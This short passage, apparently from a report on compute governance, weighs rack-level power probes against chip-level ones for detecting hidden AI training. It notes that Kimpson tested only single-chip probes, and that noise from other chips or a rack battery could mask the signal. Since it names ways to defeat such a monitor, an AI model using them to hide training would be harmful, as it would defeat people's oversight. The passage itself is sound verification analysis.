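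Putting a probe on each rack's power supply instead of on each chip would reduce the number of probes from 80,000 to about 2,200, but each probe would record 36 chips at once. Kimpson did not test a probe on more than one chip. Fluctuations from the other chips might mask hidden training on a few, and a battery in the rack could smooth away much of the signal before it reached the probe.
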